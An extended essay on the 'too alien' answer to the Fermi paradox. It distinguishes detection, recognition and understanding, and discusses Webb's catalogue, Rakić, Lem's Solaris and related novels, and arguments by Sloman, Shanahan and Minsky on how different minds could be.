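# Mutually unrecognizable minds: the "too alien" answer to the Fermi paradox

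## What is the "too alien" answer to the Fermi paradox?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other intelligences are common and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In the summer of 1950, he went to lunch at Los Alamos with Edward Teller, Herbert York and Emil Konopinski, and they talked about flying saucers on the way. The conversation had moved on when Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?", and the others understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. York later remembered Fermi making quick estimates and concluding that Earth should have had visitors many times already, but Teller remembered hardly any follow-up. Fermi never published on the subject, so it is uncertain how much of the paradox he had in mind.

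Estimates of that sort are easy to imitate. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote the number of civilizations now signalling in our Galaxy as a product:

$$N = R \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

Here $R$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ the number of planets suitable for life around each such star. The next three factors are the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears ($f_l$), the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent ($f_i$), and the fraction of intelligent species that learn to signal between stars ($f_c$). $L$ is the number of years they keep it up. Take one new star a year, planets around half of them, two suitable planets each, life and intelligence certain to follow, one species in ten that signals, and a million years of signalling. Then $N$ is 100,000. (The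 physicist Stephen Webb, whose illustrative numbers these are, prints a million. The product is a tenth of that, but since nobody knows the last four factors the slip hardly matters.)

The possibility of interstellar travel strengthens the argument. Even slow ships, almost within reach of present technology, could settle the whole Galaxy in about 5 to 50 million years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so this would take at most half of one per cent of its age. Many stars are much older than the Sun, and a single civilization that started early and wanted to expand would have been enough. Michael Hart made this case in 1975, starting from the fact that no beings from elsewhere are on Earth now, and Frank Tipler added that self-replicating probes could spread through the Galaxy without a crew. Yet nobody has found a probe or an abandoned mine in the Solar System. SETI, the search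 for extraterrestrial intelligence by looking for signals or other traces of technology, has been running since 1960 and has found nothing that only aliens could explain.

Most answers give up part of the expectation: life is rare, say, or civilizations die young. The "too alien" answer keeps the expectation and puts the trouble in how minds judge one another. It makes three claims:

1. Other intelligences exist, and some of them are near enough for us to detect their traces and for them to detect ours.
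2. They differ greatly from us.
3. The difference blocks recognition in both directions, so that neither side takes the other for a mind.

The second claim does very little by itself. An octopus differs greatly from a person, and people still see that it is clever. What the answer needs is a difference of the particular kind that hides intelligence from another intelligence, and that is a much stronger thing to assert. (The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem built several books around differences of this kind.)

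### Detection, recognition and understanding

A tenant hears knocking in the heating pipe. Hearing it is *detection* of a physical trace, even if the tenant assumes the pipe is just warming up and ignores it. Deciding that somebody upstairs is hitting the pipe is *recognition*, the judgement that the trace comes from an intelligence. Working out that the neighbour wants the music turned down is *understanding*.

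Failure at each of these stages bears differently on the Fermi paradox. If detection fails because the signal is too weak or the source too far away, the silence has an ordinary explanation that doesn't depend on how strange aliens are. If recognition fails, we may already have recorded the evidence and mistaken it for something mundane. If only understanding fails, there is no paradox, because we would already know that aliens exist. Webb's example of failed understanding is the Voynich Manuscript, a 234-page book on fifteenth-century vellum in a script that nobody had been able to read. Its author was human, with human senses and a more or less familiar culture, so a message from another star would presumably be even harder to understand. But Webb insists that whether we can understand aliens is a separate question from whether they exist.

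Now suppose the tenant taps on the pipe too, and the neighbour also puts it down to the plumbing. This is *mutual non-recognition*, in which two intelligences could detect each other but neither judges the other to be intelligent. It matters that the failure is mutual, because the answer has to explain both why we notice nobody and why nobody addresses us. Our own failure to recognize aliens explains only the first. Aliens who had recognized us could send a signal designed for us to notice, such as pulses counting off the first few prime numbers. A one-sided version of the answer therefore has to add either that they do not want to contact us or that no signal of theirs could get through to us. If they fail to recognize us as well, the answer needs no such addition, because they would see no one on Earth to address.

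Far fewer writers have asked whether aliens would recognize our intelligence than whether we would recognize theirs. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) ask the first question in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*. They observe that people tend to assume a more advanced intelligence contains ours as an earlier stage and so must understand it. A weaker assumption is that it would at least see that we are intelligent, even if it could not follow our thinking. They consider what would happen if both assumptions were wrong. Such an intelligence would not recognize our buildings and broadcasts as the work of minds, or the numbers and equations that people expect to be universal.

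Their reason is evolutionary. Human intelligence makes up for our lack of claws and armour. A species that meets the same problems with other adaptations might have an intelligence that serves other purposes, and might not judge life on Earth by intelligence at all. Their scenario therefore also differs from the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens know about us and leave us alone as if in a reserve. Those aliens must have noticed something that sets humans apart.

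Szocik and Abylkasymova call this a thought experiment, and it supports no more than a possibility, although their title is much bolder. The weak part of their argument is the comparison with fish, which they suggest may be intelligent on some scale we have not devised. They concede that a fish's brain rules out much of what a human brain can do, but reply that ours might look just as limited to a sufficiently different observer. That may be true, but people who study fish do notice that fish learn. Mutual non-recognition requires that such an observer see no intelligence in us at all, rather than just a low level of it.

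### The idea in Webb's catalogue

The best-known collection of answers is Webb's book *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... Where Is Everybody?*, which had fifty solutions in 2002 and has seventy-five in the second edition of 2015. Webb sorts the first 74 into three classes: aliens are or were here (Solutions 1 to 10), they exist but we have yet to find evidence of them (11 to 50), or they do not exist (51 to 74). Number 75 is Webb's own view. No solution is called "too alien". The idea is spread over three neighbouring solutions in the second class, only one of which is really about recognition.

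In Solution 32, "They Have No Desire to Communicate", Webb allows that aliens may have senses, drives and emotions unlike ours, or a form we can't imagine. This is nearly all of the second claim of the "too alien" answer. But he then discusses why aliens might choose not to talk to us. They may be afraid of other civilizations, lack curiosity, find us too dull to talk to, or want to spare us the discouragement of meeting superior beings. These are mostly reasons for aliens to ignore us if they already know or suspect that we exist.

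Webb is not persuaded by any of them. To the astronomer who told him that advanced civilizations would no more talk to us than we talk to insects, he replies that biologists have gone to great trouble over the dance of the honeybee and the flashes of fireflies. He adds that indifference to humans would not explain why we never see aliens dealing with each other. (He also raises the uniformity objection, that a solution must hold for nearly every civilization and not just for some.)

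Solution 33, "They Develop a Different Mathematics", starts from the view that mathematics grows out of particular brains in particular surroundings. A species might then have a mathematics that works well in its own environment but never leads to a radio transmitter. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether mathematics could vary that much. If it could, nobody in Webb's scenario would transmit, so contact would fail at detection rather than recognition, because there would be no trace to recognize.

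Webb's Solution 34, "They Are Calling but We Don't Recognize the Signal", deals directly with recognition. Webb supposes that a civilization with different mathematics, or one millions of years ahead of ours, is transmitting to us now, and asks whether we would know the signal was artificial. Much of SETI listens near the natural radio frequency of hydrogen and at simple multiples of it, on the theory that anyone would think of those frequencies. Aliens with different mathematical habits might see nothing special in them. Webb considers this a minor difficulty because we can always search more frequencies. The more serious problem is that a signal could arrive at a frequency we already monitor and still look like a natural emission, as a very efficiently encoded message would. Webb regards the full scenario built on this, in which old civilizations talk among themselves and no longer bother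 with newcomers, as untestable.

Even here, the failure is only on the human side, because the aliens are either signaling or have at least considered beings like us and lost interest. Szocik and Abylkasymova complain that the scenarios in the SETI literature, for which they cite Webb, all assume that aliens know or will learn that humans are intelligent. This criticism is roughly fair to Solution 34 but less fair to Solution 33, in which a species without radio might never learn that humans exist.

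Three other entries look as if they might belong here:

- Solution 43, "They Are Somewhere but the Universe is Stranger Than We Imagine", covers species that have moved to a non-physical state, took up telepathy or left for parallel universes. These beings are strange enough, but they are out of reach, and so again the breakdown is at detection.
- Solution 45, "We Live in a Postbiological Universe", comes from the historian of science Steven Dick, who argues that old civilizations will have replaced themselves with artificial intelligence or merged with it. One consequence Webb draws is that their minds might differ from ours so much that communication is impossible. This is the second claim again, joined to a failure of understanding.
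- Solution 73, "Consciousness is Not Inevitable", is the nearest of the three. Webb takes it from Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, in which intelligence does perfectly well without awareness. Such creatures would have no urge to reach out, and would not grasp why we might want to talk to them. That supplies something like the aliens' half of a mutual failure, though by way of indifference. Webb files it under "They Don't Exist", because the beings that turn out to be rare are the conscious ones.

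The 2002 edition had no "too alien" entry either. It already contained the solutions on reluctance, mathematics and the unrecognized signal. The 2015 edition added the one on consciousness, after *Blindsight* came out in 2006.

### Rakić's version

The most sweeping recent statement of the idea is *A non-anthropocentric solution to the Fermi paradox*, by the bioethicist Rakić (2024). Rakić divides the existing answers into three classes. In exceptionality solutions, Earth or intelligence is rare. In annihilation solutions, civilizations are destroyed by natural disasters, by themselves or by each other. Communication barrier solutions cover most of the rest, from distance and bad timing to the zoo hypothesis. This third class already includes the possibility that extraterrestrial life is incomprehensible to humans, which is close to what people usually mean by "too alien". Rakić proposes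 a more radical answer, which he puts in a fourth class called "lasting human epistemological limitations".

He objects that all the earlier answers are anthropocentric, chiefly in the sense that they imagine non-human beings by analogy with humans. He says this even of the suggestion that superintelligent aliens have turned into machinery we cannot observe, because that is still a story about humans being overtaken by cleverer beings. In his view, beings that we cannot perceive may always have been imperceptible to us, without intending to hide. They need not be cleverer than we are, or even sentient, and they might live all around us on Earth.

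As a verdict on every earlier answer this is hard to sustain. The Rare Earth hypothesis, which Rakić lists among the exceptionality solutions, is about planets and cells and draws no analogy between alien minds and ours. (One could reply that it treats Earth's kind of life as the only kind, which is a related fault, but not quite the one he describes.)

Rakić's main illustration is a worm or bug. It feels the effects of what people do, and may die of them, but it will never understand what killed its kin or perceive humans as humans perceive themselves. We may likewise notice the effects of other beings without recognizing what causes them. Rakić then imagines a bug that perceives only one dimension of space, and suggests that we may also be missing further dimensions of space and time, or entire universes, along with whatever lives in them. We could never detect such beings, and he allows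 that we might not experience even the consequences of what they do. If so, the proposal is compatible with any astronomical observation. The worm example shows that such limits are possible, but Rakić offers no evidence that anything lies beyond ours.

Press coverage has conflated two different answers to the Fermi paradox. Hale (2025), in *New Answer To The Fermi Paradox?*, presented the proposal as the "cognitive horizon hypothesis" and explained that we might fail to recognize such life, or even to perceive it. Only the failure to recognize it is the "too alien" answer.

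The limit Rakić describes is also a human one, and nothing in his argument makes it mutual. He thinks it likely that organisms more advanced than worms, and possibly some AI systems, observe humans in ways unknown to us. The follow-up paper, *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition* (Rakić and Katić, 2025), asks whether unobservable beings are a danger to humanity or an opportunity for it, and classifies them by whether they are intellectually and morally superior or inferior to us. It assumes that the more intelligent ones could detect humans and make contact, while the less intelligent ones almost certainly could not. On these assumptions, the failure to detect each other is mutual only between humans and less intelligent beings, whose absence is not what makes the Fermi paradox puzzling.

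The remaining aliens, the clever ones, can see us but have apparently said nothing. They may not be interested, or they may have spoken and we noticed no more than a worm notices of a gardener's conversation. Rakić and Katić do not say which. The question does not arise for Szocik and Abylkasymova, because the aliens they describe have not noticed that there is anyone here to talk to.

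## How do humans fail to recognize alien minds in Lem's fiction?

Lem (1921–2006) wrote about failed contact for most of his career, from *The Man from Mars* in 1946 to *Fiasco* in 1987. Two of his novels and one short piece from a book of imaginary reviews can serve as thought experiments about the "too alien" answer. If Lem can describe consistently and in detail how intelligent, well-equipped people study something for decades without learning whether it thinks, then such a failure is conceivable. He cannot show that it is likely, because he picks the facts himself.

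### *Solaris*

In *Solaris* (Lem, 1961), a planet circles two suns, one red and one blue. Astronomers calculate that within 500,000 years it should move half an astronomical unit (half the distance from Earth to the Sun) closer to the red sun, and that after another million years it should fall in. Later observations show the planet keeping to its orbit. This seems so absurd that some scientists try to discredit their colleagues or their colleagues' computers. The first expedition surveys the planet from above and finds barren islands, an ocean and no trace of life.

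In *Solaris*, astronomers have already detected the book's best clue to an alien mind, an orbit that something must be correcting, but many of them take it for a mistake.

A later expedition lands on Solaris and disagrees about what its ocean is. The physicists find that local gravity varies with changes in the ocean's substance, and they conclude that the ocean steers the planet and must be an extraordinarily complex structure. The biologists see the same substance as a single monstrous, primitive cell, several miles thick in places. A conservative group maintains that it is a rare geological formation and has nothing to do with life. By the time Kris Kelvin, the psychologist who narrates the novel, is a student, most scientists accept that the ocean is the planet's one living inhabitant, but far fewer accept that it is rational.

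Solaristics, the science that grows up around the ocean, never settles whether the ocean has a mind. The ocean rebuilds the electronic instruments that researchers lower into it, so nobody knows what the instruments are measuring. The same stimulus brings a violent burst of signals one day and silence the next. Mathematicians find structures in the signals that resemble known relations between energy and matter, and infer a planet-sized brain absorbed in a monologue about the universe. Others call this mythology. The newspapers like the idea of a "cosmic yogi" that has understood the futility of all action, but Kelvin rejects it because the ocean constantly throws up structures, some of them larger than cities.

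Even the catalogue of these structures is inconsistent. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021), in *Revisiting Solaris*, point out that the Solarists list about three hundred forms that recur fairly regularly, although Kelvin says the ocean rarely repeats itself. He thinks seventy-eight years of research have produced no progress.

The ocean steers its planet, which is an impressive feat, but a mindless mechanism could perhaps do the same. Nothing the ocean does in response to people shows whether it has a mind.

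Shortly before Kelvin arrives at the research station above the ocean, the crew bombards the surface with X-rays, without authorization, as Tembo (2024) notes in *The Fathomless Ocean of Objectivity*. Afterwards each scientist wakes to find a "visitor", a living person from his memory. Kelvin's visitor is his wife, Harey, who killed herself ten years earlier. (The 1970 English translation calls her Rheya and renames Kelvin's colleague Snaut as Snow.) The visitors know only what their hosts remember, recover from any injury and cannot bear to be out of their hosts' sight.

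Snaut comments on all this in the book's most famous line, "We have no need for other worlds. We need mirrors." He means that explorers who talk of contact are anthropocentric because they really want an ideal image of their own world, and that they recoil when they meet the parts of themselves they had hidden.

### What the ocean makes of the humans

Non-recognition is mutual only if the ocean also fails to recognize humans, and the novel offers several accounts of what the ocean knows. Some Solarists suppose that it is unaware of people, just as an elephant does not see an ant on its back. *Las razones del silencio cósmico* (Bąk, 2024) cites this as a case where both sides fail to notice each other because of their difference in size. The visitors make that hard to believe, because whatever produced Harey had registered something in Kelvin's head.

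Rieger (2022), in *The "alien" alien in Stanislaw Lem's Solaris*, argues that only the humans fail, since the planet has understood the researchers well enough to build people out of their memories. One of the scientists on the station suggests instead that the planet's ocean may have copied their deepest memories without knowing what they meant to anyone, as if people had learned to build one of the ocean's own structures and thrown it into the waves without knowing what it was for.

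This third account fits the rest of the novel best. During the first two years of research, the ocean reproduced parts of the instruments lowered into it, then lost interest. Nobody concludes from this that it thought the instruments had minds. Copying a dead woman from a sleeper's memory may be the same operation on a more complicated object. If so, the ocean has detected humans in great detail without recognizing that they have minds.

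There is some evidence against this. The crew broadcasts a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into the ocean, hoping to tell it about the suffering it causes, and after that the visitors whom the scientists destroy do not come back. Csicsery-Ronay (2014), in *The Book is the Alien*, first published in 1985, infers from this that the message got through. He also gives weight to Snaut's guess that the ocean is learning about death through the visitors. A being that wanted to know what death is to humans would have recognized them already. Still, the timing is weak evidence, because no experiment on the planet ever gives the same result twice.

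*Solaris* does not solve the Fermi paradox. People found the planet with telescopes, travelled to it and filled a library with arguments about whether its ocean thinks. They never fully settle the question, but many suspect a mind and cannot work out what it is doing or why, so their failure is mainly one of understanding. For the sky to look empty, nobody could even suspect a mind. A galaxy full of such oceans might look quiet from Earth, but only because they neither travel nor transmit, which would make it a failure of detection.

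### Where critics place the failure

A writer for the Polish culture site Culture.pl blames the failure of Solaristics on human culture and mentality rather than on the nature of the ocean, arguing that scientists see what they expect. The writer gives two real examples. Observatories had photographed Pluto fourteen times before Clyde Tombaugh discovered it in 1930, but nobody had been looking for it. From 1978, the American satellite Nimbus 7 recorded the hole in the ozone layer, but its software set the extreme values aside as errors. A British team using 25-year-old instruments finally reported the ozone loss in 1985.

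These are good examples of detection without recognition, and the early quarrel over the orbit of Solaris closely resembles the second. But both failures ended once somebody looked properly. The "too alien" answer requires that people keep failing to recognize alien minds however carefully they look.

Bąk also attributes the failure to humans, and she suggests why it might last. She draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear to consciousness. On one phenomenological account, we see that a worm is alive without having to infer it, because its movement resembles that of our own bodies. If a body had no such resemblance to ours, we might never wonder whether it was alive.

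Her clearest case is *Fiasco*. A human expedition exchanges intelligible messages with the inhabitants of the planet Quinta, then sends a man down to see them. He searches among rough, wart-like mounds, breaks one open, and forgets to send the signal that would stop his ship from attacking. As the ship opens fire, he realizes that he has been looking at the Quintans. This failure to recognize their bodies would not help explain the paradox either, since the crew had already recognized their intelligence from their messages.

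Geier (1992), in *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean*, argues that better scientists would have understood the ocean no better. He follows the psychologist Klaus Holzkamp, who holds that things in the human world have meaning because people make them and use them for their own purposes. The ocean is outside all human work and purposes, so it "means nothing as an object", and human words cannot describe it.

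This argument seems to prove too much. Galaxies also stand outside human work, and Geier quotes Lem as saying that a galaxy means nothing and simply exists, yet astronomers have learned a great deal about galaxies. Geier's argument is stronger if he means only that we cannot read purposes into the ocean, but then it is about understanding.

Geier also asks how readers can follow descriptions of something so strange, and gives three readings. In the first, Lem builds the ocean from the various senses of the word "plasma", such as the living substance of a cell, the fluid of blood and ionized gas. In the second, the descriptions are full of images of female sexuality and birth. In the third, the ocean is like an unconscious that produces things without meaning anything by them. Lem had little patience for the erotic side of the story. In a comment reprinted in the wiki article *Solaris (novel)*,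 he responded to reviews of the 2002 film by writing that he had only wanted to show people meeting something that certainly exists but does not fit human concepts.

At the end of the novel Kelvin decides to stay near the ocean, and most critics believe that he has broken out of the human point of view. Csicsery-Ronay objects that Kelvin could see the limits of human thought from outside only if contact had given him that standpoint, so this reading assumes that contact is possible, which is the question at issue. Patrick Parrinder, a critic whom Csicsery-Ronay cites, sees Kelvin instead as another Gulliver, infatuated with creatures of another kind. Csicsery-Ronay argues that readers cannot choose between these interpretations, because everything they know about the ocean comes from Kelvin.

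Lem never confirms that the ocean is a mind, so readers cannot check whether the Solarists have failed to recognize one. He therefore shows how a dispute about a possible mind could go on forever, which falls slightly short of showing a mind that goes unrecognized.

### *His Master's Voice*

*His Master's Voice* (1968) centers on doubt about whether humans can recognize an alien mind. In *Voice of the (SF) Master* (2021), Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who has written a book on the Fermi paradox, calls the novel perhaps the best ever written about SETI. Scientists discover by chance a stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost all matter, coming from a point near the star Alpha Canis Minoris. The stream carries a pattern that repeats every 416 hours. The mathematician Peter Hogarth tells the story of the secret Cold War project to decode it.

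The project produces some partial results, at least one of them dangerous enough to threaten civilization. The scientists find that the signal assists complex biochemical reactions, and they wonder whether it helped life to begin on Earth. They never learn what it means, if it means anything. Late in the book, the weary researchers hear three radical hypotheses, one of which is that the signal has no sender and comes from ordinary astrophysical processes.

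That hypothesis reverses the lesson critics usually take from *Solaris*. Anthropocentrism may have kept the Solarists from recognizing a mind, but here it may have led people to mistake a natural process for a letter. A scientist who tries to be more open to strange minds will make this second mistake more often.

Ćirković draws several lessons for SETI:

- The source had been active for a billion years or more before anyone could build a detector for it. Our ability to detect signals therefore grows in jumps, and SETI researchers should separate the question of what they can detect from the question of which civilizations exist at the same time as ours.
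- A natural origin would make the paradox worse. If the neutrinos encourage life, they must have done so on many planets besides Earth, and we should have many neighbours.
- A genuine letter would not resolve it either. A Galaxy with exactly two civilizations, ourselves and the Senders, is almost as puzzling as a Galaxy with one.

The first lesson concerns detection and would hold even if the Senders were just like us. The third is more relevant to the "too alien" answer, because one unrecognized signal, however exotic, would not explain the rest of the silence. Ćirković also values Lem for pushing readers out of comfortable habits of thought, which is a reason to consider more hypotheses but does not make any of them more probable.

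The failure in this novel is also one-sided. Nothing suggests that the Senders, if they exist, have ever detected humans, so they have had no chance to misjudge them.

### "The New Cosmogony"

"The New Cosmogony" appeared in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), Lem's collection of reviews of nonexistent books. It is written as a Nobel lecture by a physicist, Alfred Testa, who has revived an idea from a forgotten book by Aristides Acheropoulos. Krob (2021), in *Hráč Stanisław Lem*, reads the lecture as if it were science and asks which parts of current physics would have to be given up if it were true.

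Acheropoulos begins with the silence of the universe. Our Solar System is about five billion years old, and some civilizations may have been developing for ten billion. People expect beings that old to own gigantic machines, and they see none. Acheropoulos replies that such beings no longer use machines. Their tools are the laws of nature, and the universe as we observe it is their work. Testa calls them the Players and describes how this came about:

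1. The first civilizations arise in a universe whose physics differs from place to place, and each begins to alter the laws around it.
2. The altered regions run into each other, and the collisions release enormous energies. The faint radiation that fills all of space is a remnant of them.
3. The Players realize that they are not alone. No information can pass from one physics to another, so they cannot negotiate, but they all arrive at the same policy of limiting the damage.
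4. The laws we know put that policy into effect. The speed of light hampers communication, the expansion of the universe keeps civilizations apart as their number grows, and the one-way direction of time stops anyone from going back to change the settings.

Two laws of cosmic silence follow. The first is that no younger civilization can discover the Players, because they send no messages and their activity is the background against which anyone would look for it. The second is that the Players do not contact younger civilizations, because they do not know those civilizations' particular circumstances and will not send messages blindly.

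Unlike *Solaris*, the idea of the Players would explain an empty sky. Anyone who has measured the speed of light has detected the Players' work but mistaken it for nature.

Krob finds two serious faults in the story. He dates the background radiation to about a million years after the Big Bang (the usual figure is nearer 400,000) and the first protogalaxies to about a billion, so the debris would be far older than the collisions. Lem also never explains how regions of different physics can destroy one another when no information can pass between them. A third problem is that the earliest stars had no heavy elements around them from which planets could form, but this became less serious in January 2021, when astronomers reported a rocky planet orbiting a star about ten billion years old.

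The story has another gap, which bears more directly on the Fermi paradox. The expansion of the universe does not separate the stars within a galaxy, because gravity holds them together, and the speed of light does not prevent slow ships from settling ours. The story therefore accounts for the oldest civilizations much better than for those only a few million years ahead of us. Those would still be using machines, and we should be able to see them.

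The Players accept that young civilizations may exist and choose not to contact them, so their silence is not a failure of recognition. This makes the story a one-sided version of the "too alien" answer, with a motive added. The Players' thinking is not very strange either. As Krob notes, the same kind of logic arises under every physics in the story, and Players who cannot communicate reach much the same decisions. This is an extreme case of convergence, the tendency of separately formed minds to develop the same concepts because they face the same problems. The Players escape notice because of what they can do, and humans with the same powers would be just as hard to find.

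## How different from ours could a mind be?

Lem imagined both extremes. The ocean of Solaris has so little in common with its visitors that they cannot tell whether it thinks, while the Players all settle on the same policy without exchanging messages. The "too alien" answer works only if real aliens are more like the ocean. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about how far minds can differ, though few had the Fermi paradox in mind.

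### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published the paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". This space is the full range of minds that could exist, including human minds. In *The Book of Minds*, the science writer Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length and presents it as a plea to include animals and computers in the discussion of what a mind is.

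Sloman starts with familiar differences, such as those between infants and adults, chimpanzees and mice, or identical computers running different programs. He then denies that any single boundary separates things with minds from things without. A thermostat and an amoeba both respond to their surroundings, the amoeba in a much richer way, but there is no smooth scale from thermostats through amoebas to humans. Sloman proposes describing each system by what it can and can't do, including internal processes such as recognizing a face, and he expects the resulting space of systems to have many extremes.

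If Sloman is right, a species could do things no human can follow and fail at things a small child finds easy. It would then be neither ahead of us nor behind us on a single scale, which is how people tend to picture aliens. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, adds that abilities found together in humans could exist separately. An artificial system might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and no capacity to suffer.

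*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software, on the grounds that if minds are wholly physical, a program could simulate any of them accurately. On that view there are infinitely many possible minds, but they need not be very different from one another. There are infinitely many whole numbers too, and they are all rather alike. The "too alien" answer depends on how much minds differ in the respects that make them recognizable, and on which minds evolution is likely to produce. Yampolskiy also limits the discussion to minds that can actively interact with their environment and with other minds, which leaves out some of the strangest candidates.

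### Shanahan's map and its empty corner

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, turned Sloman's phrase into a diagram in his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*, quoted at length in the blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2016). Its axes are human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and humans are high on both. A "zombie", which behaves like a person but isn't conscious, is level with us on the first axis and at the bottom of the second.

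Shanahan also plots beings with human-level intelligence whose behaviour hardly resembles ours. We would come to accept some of these, extraterrestrial or artificial, as conscious after enough time in their company, though we would have to change our language to describe them. Others would never seem conscious to us, however long we watched. Shanahan calls the strange but conscious beings "conscious exotica", and allows that some may be more intelligent and more conscious than we are.

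In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) redrew the map of possible minds, placing a brick, a bee, an octopus and a cat by their capacity for consciousness and their likeness to humans. One corner is for beings with a great capacity for consciousness and almost no likeness to humans. Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability" and argues that it is empty, though it seems to be where a "too alien" mind would belong.

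*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) bases this reasoning on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People learn to use words like "conscious" among other people, by going on what everyone can observe. To apply such a word to a creature less like us, we have to "engineer an encounter" with it, which means putting ourselves in a position to interact with it in light of the purposes we can make out in its behaviour. Divers and biologists have encountered enough octopuses, and learned enough about their nervous systems, to change how the rest of us talk about them. In 2022 the British Parliament recognized octopuses in law as sentient, after a report judged with high confidence that they meet seven of its eight criteria for sentience.

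Shanahan's harder example is a featureless white cube found on the Moon, which does nothing except give off an odd pattern of heat. He imagines how an encounter might still come about:

1. Scientists find that the heat comes from a kind of computation.
2. They work out that part of the computation simulates a world of objects, and that another part controls one of those objects, as a mind controls a body.
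3. Engineers add an object of their own to the simulated world and steer it from outside, so that a person can go in and meet whatever is there.

Nobody would know yet whether the thing in the cube was conscious, but people could begin to find out, as they did with the octopus. (Shanahan admits that the story is fanciful. It assumes, for one thing, that the aliens live at roughly our speed.)

If the best scientists tried all this and the behaviour remained unintelligible, Shanahan thinks it would be a mistake to say that the thing might still be conscious in a way closed to us. The word "conscious" would have no use in describing it, he argues, and there would be no hidden fact about whether it was conscious. He puts such a thing "down there with the brick" on the map, if it belongs there at all.

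Even if one accepts all of this, it settles less about aliens than it seems to, because the map is about consciousness and the Fermi paradox is about beings that build things. A philosophical zombie could build a radio telescope. Shanahan also says that on a third axis, for complexity, the inscrutable thing might be a long way from the brick. So he leaves room for enormously complicated things that we could never make sense of, though he won't call them conscious. He pictures scientists studying such a thing because it is so obviously complicated, whereas the "too alien" answer works only if they overlook it.

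### Minsky's case for convergence

Sloman's space describes the minds that could exist, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was more interested in which minds would actually arise. Minsky (1985) argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that we will be able to converse with aliens, if they are willing, because they will think much as we do. He calls the arguments for this convergence "very weak" and then makes them as strongly as possible.

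Minsky argues that aliens should share some of our basic ideas and methods because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A problem-solver needs the idea of a thing to manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal to manage time. It also needs ways to break a hard problem into easier ones, to remember what worked before and to plan before filling in details. Minsky sees no alternatives to these that could easily evolve.

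Minsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems quickly, such as how to build a spaceship. He doesn't count coral animals as intelligent, though they build on a larger scale than the Pyramids. He also doesn't credit birds with discovering flight, because evolution took something like a trillion bird-years to produce it, while people needed a few hundred person-years.

Minsky's other argument, which he calls sparseness, is that very simple ideas are few and far apart. If two simple processes do similar things, they are usually the same process. Any mind that develops from simple beginnings will therefore come across the same few ideas early on.

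The evidence is an experiment with Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, set out to list all possible machines, starting with the smallest, and see what each one did. They got through the first few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky calls these A-machines, and thinks that any process similar but not identical to them must be so much more complicated that no mind would find it first.

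A few thousand machines is a very small sample. Take machines with two symbols and $n$ internal states. The table of rules has $2n$ entries. Each entry fixes which of two symbols to write, which of two ways to move, and which of the $n$ states comes next or whether to stop. The number of machines is therefore

$$(4(n+1))^{2n}$$

which is 64 for one state, 20,736 for two and almost 17 million for three. Counted this way, the trial would have ended before the two-state machines ran out. Minsky could fairly reply that the simplest machines are the ones that matter, since his claim is about what minds find first.

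The choice of machine is a more serious worry. A Turing machine already works with separate symbols on separate squares of tape, so it is not surprising that counting them is the first thing it does. What is simple for one kind of machinery may be complicated for another. A brain that worked by mixing fluids might average two quantities easily but have great difficulty counting to five.

Minsky also offers evidence from arithmetic itself, which doesn't depend on any machine. Try to leave out the number 4, and say that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and by the time everything is consistent you have only renamed the old numbers. Or make 139 and 145 the same number. Then 6 is zero and 4 plus 5 is 3, which is no use for keeping track of real things. As a schoolboy Minsky spent days looking for an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and he concluded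 that there isn't one. (In a sense there is. Set three signs at 120 degrees to each other, so that equal amounts of all three cancel out. But the result is just the complex numbers, which mathematicians already had, and that is rather a point in Minsky's favour.)

Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many variations. He also says that his arguments may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, in which beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might not be able to understand aliens who no longer care about these things, although he hopes that we could still talk with them about the limits on space and time. This is quite a large concession, since many of the civilizations in the Fermi paradox would be millions of years older than ours.

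### Could aliens do without whole numbers?

Most people expect aliens to agree with us about mathematics, so it is a good place to test the two views. Webb's Solution 33, on aliens with a different mathematics, includes creatures whose environment is continuous and who never form the integers. If they lived in a deep ocean with nothing to count, they might understand flow, pressure and temperature extremely well, and have a subtle mathematics of all three, without needing integers.

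Minsky gives a partial answer in a reply to an imaginary critic who suggests that aliens might see the world as one steady flow. A scene with fifty features has $2^{50}$ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A creature that took in each scene whole would never see the same one twice, so it could never learn from experience. To learn, it has to pick out parts that recur. Those parts can be counted, though the creature won't necessarily count them.

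A different reply is that nobody can build a radio without mathematics much like ours. To tune a transmitter is to choose a frequency, which is a number of cycles per second. In the simplest tuned circuit it is

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

where $L$ and $C$ measure how strongly the coil and the capacitor store energy. Aliens could write this in some unimaginable notation. They would still need to know the relation in some form, or get round it by a great deal of trial and error.

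The ocean creatures would probably discover the integers by studying waves carefully, even if they had never seen two pebbles. A wave trapped between two walls settles only into patterns in which a whole number of half-wavelengths fits the gap, so its possible frequencies are one, two, three and more times the lowest.

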